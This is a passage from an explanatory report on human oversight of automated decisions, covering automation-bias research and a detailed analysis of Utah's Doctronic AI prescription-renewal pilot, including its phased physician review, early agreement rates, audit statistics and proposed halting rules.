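Another reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Corrêa and colleagues argue that it makes a person answerable for the decision, which matters because an AI system can't be liable, and that it lets someone respond to circumstances that no one foresaw when writing the rules. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline. These are good reasons to have a person decide, but much weaker reasons to have a reviewer who never speaks to the applicant and cannot explain the model's answer.

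Green's argument is strongest against laws that permit a system because a person will check it, without requiring anyone to test whether the checks work. The hotline studies show that poor review is not inevitable, but they do not rebut this argument, because researchers had to measure the staff's performance to learn that it was good.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

If the machine's answer biases the reviewer, one remedy is to hide it until she has recorded her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar measures with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants chose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. Participants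 liked the most effective designs least. The study suggests that an explanation of the kind Article 14 encourages is not enough by itself to stop reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer rely on it less, but they don't get better at telling when it is wrong. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read images with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so both h and f in the notation above rose. Asking reviewers to decide first is therefore most useful where they are at least as good as the model, or where accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than overturning a right one.

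It also uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. An insurer could lose less time by applying it only to proposed refusals. Mello and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They would let AI approve straightforward requests and make insurers attest that a professional assesses the more complex ones without being given an AI-written summary and a recommended denial.

### Planted test cases

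Because real threats are rare, airport scanners occasionally add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then sees on the screen whether she found it. A refill service could do the same with invented messages, such as one in which the patient reports a cough but the model's summary reads "no complaints".

Laboratory evidence suggests that this can improve performance as well as measure it. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. People did miss fewer rare targets after a short burst of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied people supervising a simulated life-support system with a computer aid. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed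 it when it was wrong.

Planted cases can also be used to estimate h and f. If a service plants 60 wrong recommendations over several months and a reviewer corrects 45, her estimated h is 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The service should plant correct recommendations too, or a reviewer could score perfectly by overturning everything. It must also remove the planted cases before anyone dispenses tablets for them.

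The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had been right, and that they lacked guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test whether that would help.

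### Recorded reasons

People check a machine's advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In another simulated flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than participants who did not expect to justify either. Being told to justify something else, such as their speed, did not have this effect. An insurer that monitors only how many files a doctor closes per hour may therefore get fast decisions with little checking.

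A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it before they decide and don't know which answer their audience prefers. If they learn of it afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already done. If a doctor knows that her employer wants denials, having to give written reasons may only teach her to justify denials better.

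Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the software, so agreeing is quicker. A fairer design would require a reason either way, citing a fact from the original file. For the refill, the reviewer could write "dry cough since spring, on lisinopril, needs assessment" but not just "agree with recommendation". A supervisor or auditor has to read at least some of the reasons, because the evidence concerns people who expected to explain themselves to someone, not people filling in a box.

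## How Utah layers human review over automated prescription renewals

Doctronic's AI prescription pilot in Utah began in January 2026 with a physician approving every renewal, but the state plans to withdraw most of that review in stages if the system proves safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the final version, which the state and the company signed in October 2025. Utah's oversight matters more because the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

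### From the drug list to the pharmacy

The agreement permits renewals of 192 medicines, including lisinopril, the blood pressure drug in the refill example. The list leaves out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or remotely.

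A patient first proves her identity through an outside verification service, then photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the name, medicine and dose from the photo and checks that the name is hers. Doctronic also queries Surescripts, a network that holds US patients' dispensing records, and sends the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. The query would not detect a dose change if the doctor told the patient to take one and a half tablets but never wrote a new prescription.

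The AI then interviews her about the medicine and dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms. A woman with a dry cough should get at least two chances to mention it, when the AI asks about side effects and when it asks about symptoms.

After the interview, the AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. It must escalate when a case is complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication of the medicine. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation but gives no values. It also doesn't specify how the decision is divided between a language model and fixed rules.

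The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that an AI produced the renewal, can refer it to a Doctronic physician for review. A language model checks every conversation for quality and safety.

Patients get much less help when the software cannot read the label in their photographs or match the name. It tells them that it is unable to assist and gives them an email address for technical support. A patient may be refused this way despite having a valid prescription, because her photo is blurred or her surname changed when she married. The agreement does not send these false refusals to a clinician.

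### Three phases of review

In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every renewal, but only after the system has issued it. In Phase Three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in Phase Two, but the agreement requires full review at that stage.

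A physician who spots a mistake in Phase One can prevent it from reaching the patient. In Phase Two the patient may already have collected the tablets, in which case the physician can only call her and cancel the rest. The state says the Phase Two review must happen soon after the renewal, but the agreement sets no deadline. In Phase Three, more than nine in ten renewals will get no physician review unless someone escalates them.

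The agreement names the measures the state will use to judge the system, such as how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two can begin, but neither document defines that term.

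About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The agreement's twelve-month term was due to end later that month but could be extended once, by up to a year. It is not publicly clear whether the state granted the extension, or whether the pilot had reached Phase Two by December 2026.

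### What the first results show

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second physician accepted the renewal | 43 |
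| Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI escalated the request | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician judged the escalation overcautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore disagreed with the AI's recommendation in about 6.5% of all requests, and physicians considered another 8.7% needlessly escalated. Together, these make up about 15% of requests.

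According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first physician in the 6.5% of cases wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The patients might have turned out to be eligible once the results arrived, so the 6.5% is not a rate of false approvals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic, in its own analyses, rated the disagreements as at most "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

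The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations. The state also reports that the first or second physician accepted 97% of them. Second physicians reviewed just the cases where the first had disagreed, so their review could only raise the acceptance rate. If they had also reviewed the cases the first had approved, they might have objected to some.

The second opinions suggest that the disagreements were not just chance. If first and second physicians had each asked for more information at random in 9% of cases, the second physicians would have accepted about 91% of the disputed renewals, leaving under 1% of the AI's recommendations unresolved. The actual share was about 3%. Both physicians probably noticed a real gap in some of these renewal requests, though a second physician who knew of a colleague's objection may have been more cautious.

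Doctronic supplied both the system and the physicians who reviewed its decisions. The physicians probably knew the AI's answer in each case, because recommended renewals came to them for approval and doubtful cases came as escalations, and neither news report mentions any attempt to hide this from them. Automation bias could therefore have raised the agreement rate.

A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the agreement rate measures how well the AI judged those facts but not whether it missed any that mattered. If the AI never asks about side effects and the patient doesn't mention her cough, the physician sees no sign of trouble in the record and approves the renewal, and the case counts toward the 91%.

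The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot. It also reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This agreement would be reassuring only if two physicians had independently questioned the same patients, because two who read the same incomplete interview can agree and both be wrong.

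Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found overcautious. The state has called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. An overcautious escalation makes the patient wait, but a physician still decides the case. If tuning removed all 87 overcautious escalations per 1,000 requests, the system would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians agreed should be escalated. The results from the first five months would then cover only the earlier version of the system.

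### How much 250 reviews can prove

The state has not said how many cases the percentages represent, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase One covers 250 patients, so suppose that physicians review one renewal for each of them and find no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)^250. The highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

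(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%.

Even if reviewers found no errors in Phase One, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 120 in every 10,000 renewals. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reviews, so for the 1,250 patients in the first two phases it would be 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000.

As in the earlier audit example, physicians would need to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one in 1,000. If each patient has one renewal, physicians would have about a 71% chance of seeing such an error during the first two phases.

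These figures also assume that physicians recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60% of them, 250 reviews that find no errors are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%. More reviews by the same physicians would not reveal errors that none of them can detect from the record.

The evidence is weaker still for any single medicine. With 250 patients and 192 medicines, Phase One averages about 1.3 patients per medicine, and many of those patients will be renewing common drugs such as statins. A good overall record would provide almost no evidence about a rarely requested drug with dangerous side effects. The state could require a minimum number of reviews for each type of medicine before it reduces supervision of that type.

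In Phase Three, the sample will give a good estimate of how often common errors occur but will easily miss rare ones. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, the system would have to issue 59 wrong renewals before the sample had a 95% chance of including at least one. With a 10% sample, it would have to issue 29. These numbers don't depend on how quickly the errors accumulate, so a larger service would find a fault sooner, but only after issuing just as many wrong renewals.

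At the rates in Doctronic's first results, 1,000 requests would produce 720 automatic renewals, and a physician would have wanted more information about 65 of them. A monthly sample of 5–10% would include about three to seven of those 65. With disagreements this common, the state could notice over several months if the rate doubled. The unsampled patients among the 65 would keep taking the medicine without the extra test.

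### The board, the physicians and the state

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician needs to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who skip this may spend months or years on outdated treatment. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board.

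The Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI must carry out the kind of reassessment the board described, and that a physician was reviewing every refill. Physician review of every refill is a good reason not to stop Phase One, but it doesn't justify the later phases, in which the state intends to remove that safeguard.

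The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, focused on those later phases. In June it urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and that an evaluation should also look for missed problems, wrong approvals and denials, and worse results for disadvantaged groups. The outside evaluation could meet part of this demand if the evaluators question patients themselves rather than only check Doctronic's figures.

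Relations between the state and the board have since improved, and the two have formed a joint working group. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a new procedure in which independent clinicians, and then the board's working group, review each proposed health pilot.

#### Compared with an ordinary refill

The state's best argument is that many ordinary refills get little scrutiny. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics in which a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose earlier records they don't have. Utah also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If the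 realistic alternative is a quick approval in a busy clinic, a structured interview on eight subjects may well be more thorough.

The memorandum notes limits to the comparison. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The pilot targets chronic illness, where a long medical history helps most. The memorandum gives no error rate for ordinary refills and states that national data on how carefully clinicians review them are limited. Independent physicians could resolve much of this uncertainty by assessing a few hundred renewals from Doctronic and a few hundred from ordinary clinics without knowing which were which.

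Refusing or delaying a refill can also harm patients. The memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs each year. The pilot cannot prevent most of that harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the medicine. Faster renewals don't help those patients or people who forget to take their tablets.

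It is still unknown whether the pilot reduces the rest of the harm. The Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track timeliness, adherence, safety and cost. Three months later, the state's status page reported praise for the system's round-the-clock, multilingual service but no robust evidence of benefit, because most of those measures belong to later phases. The state may therefore have to decide whether to reduce physician review before it knows how much patients benefit.

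#### Missing health records

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected. Her full health record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a note that her doctor has stopped the drug. Few of these facts will appear in the pilot's files unless the patient mentions them.

The state recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage each patient, on the first or second visit to the platform, to let it retrieve their record or to attend a free remote appointment. If the patient declines, Doctronic must record the reason. The state had also considered a stricter rule, which would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient attended the appointment.

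One argument for the milder rule was that a strict one would shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. But those people could have taken the free appointment, so the strict rule would have excluded only patients unwilling or unable to attend. The state also argued that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum names as one for which recent kidney tests matter.

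Automatic renewal can also remove a reason to see a doctor. In an article summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, who now sits on Utah's advisory group, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of these visits. Doctronic updates Surescripts but does not notify the patient's own doctor of a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

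#### Who pays for a mistake

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, but Doctronic tried to narrow that right in its terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides confirm that the company's terms have changed to clarify liability, but do not include the new wording.

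Courts have not yet decided whether an AI company bears the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) said that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even after the AI begins to decide by itself, and that the company accepts liability for itself and its physicians. The state has promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it means that the signature on a Phase Three renewal is not evidence that a physician checked it.

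#### Stricter rules for some medicines

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several medicines on the list. The memorandum responded with detailed restrictions:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list.
- Patients on the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which also makes bleeding more likely, should answer questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" should send the request to a physician. They should also have a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file.
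- The system should never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

According to the slides, the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others. Most of these restrictions are hard stops that depend on a date, a test result or a "yes" answer, so software can enforce them regardless of the AI's confidence.

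The restrictions came from clinicians who read the drug list, not from the case reviews. That supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it before launch. It also fits the arithmetic above, since a few hundred reviews could hardly have revealed a problem with flecainide. However, outside clinicians had persuaded the state to drop several riskier medicines before the pilot began, and some doubtful ones still stayed on the list.

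### What each layer can catch

| Layer | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drug list | A request for an excluded medicine | An unsafe request for a permitted one |
| Identity and label check | A request in another person's name | A genuine label for a drug the doctor has since stopped |
| Surescripts query | A newer prescription with a different dose | Spoken changes of dose, test results and diagnoses |
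| AI interview | Side effects and illnesses that the patient reports | Anything she forgets, doesn't know or isn't asked about |
| Automatic escalation | Cases that the AI recognises as doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Physician before issue | Poor judgement on the recorded facts | Facts missing from the record, and errors the physician overlooks |
| Pharmacist | Conflicts with the pharmacy's own records | Changes in health that those records don't include |
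| Physician after issue | The same errors as before issue, but possibly after the patient has taken the medicine | The same as before issue |
| Monthly sample | Common errors and a rising error rate | Most individual errors |

Having several layers adds less protection than it would if they were independent, because some of them rely on the same interview. The AI's decision, the automatic quality check and the physician's review all use what the AI asked and what the patient answered. If each independently missed 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 would pass all three. But if a patient's cough doesn't come up in the interview, all three will probably miss it.

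Whether a reviewer can catch a missed cough depends on how it was missed. If the patient mentions it and the AI overlooks it, a physician who reads the whole conversation can catch it. If the AI never asks and the patient doesn't mention it, only someone who talks to her can find out. If the medicine has begun to damage her kidneys without causing symptoms, she needs a blood test, because an interview won't reveal the damage. An independent layer of review therefore needs a new source of facts, such as a laboratory result or notes from the patient's own doctor.

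The pharmacist is one such source and, after Phase One, is usually the last person who can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug. Pharmacists will see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back. But they don't conduct the interview, and the agreement doesn't require them to make any particular check. If they object to few renewals, it could be because the renewals are sound or because the pharmacists are too busy to check them closely.

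### What a complete design would add

#### Audits of refusals

Refusals get more scrutiny under Utah's agreement than in many other systems. Doctronic must report each month how many requests its AI denied, how many of those a physician reviewed and how often the physician agreed. Physicians assessed the escalations, which is the only reason the state knows that 31% of them were overcautious. But the monthly sample in Phase Three consists of "processed renewals", which may leave out patients whose requests never reached that stage.

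A complete audit would draw separate random samples from renewals, escalations, requests that ended at the photo or identity check, and interviews that patients abandoned. An independent clinician would then interview a sample of patients from each group without seeing the AI's notes. This is expensive, but it is the only one of these audits that can reveal questions the AI failed to ask. If 300 such interviews found no serious omissions, they would show only that the rate of serious omissions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

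#### An appeal that reaches a person

A Doctronic patient can ask for a physician at any point and complain to the state. Both rights should be just as easy to use when the software rejects her photo. In a few minutes, a person could look at the label, call the pharmacy and let the request continue.

The appeal also needs a deadline, because a correct answer is of little use to a patient whose tablets have run out. The agreement measures the time from request to renewal only from Phase Three onward, and sets no limit on how long a patient may wait after escalation. The service already has a record of when each patient last collected her medicine and how many days it covers, so it could put those who will run out soonest first.

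#### A rule for halting

Utah can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the Department of Commerce says the state can modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. Because those benchmarks have no numbers, officials would have to decide what counts as failure after seeing the results. By then, the company and the state would both have an interest in continuing the pilot.

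They could instead commit to a threshold in advance. Suppose physicians review 200 randomly chosen renewals a month, and the service must stop issuing renewals without prior approval if four or more contain a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, this rule will stop those renewals by mistake in about 2% of months. If the rate is 3%, the rule has about an 85% chance of stopping them in any given month. At 1%, the chance is only about one in seven, so a state that considers 1% unacceptable needs larger samples or must combine results from several months.

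Officials may object that a count is too crude, because one fatal interaction is worse than four missing blood tests. They can add a second rule that any serious injury linked to a renewal immediately returns that medicine to full physician review. Both rules would be minimum requirements, and the state could still act sooner.

If automated renewals were halted, patients could still get their refills, because the pilot could return to Phase One, in which a physician approves each one first. The company would have to keep enough physicians available to do this. Otherwise, the state would have to choose between allowing unsafe renewals and leaving patients without medicine.

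When Doctronic changes the system, the count of reviewed cases should restart, at least for the patients and medicines affected. An adjusted threshold, a new language model or an addition to the drug list can all change the error rate. Mello has warned that vendors may alter a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.
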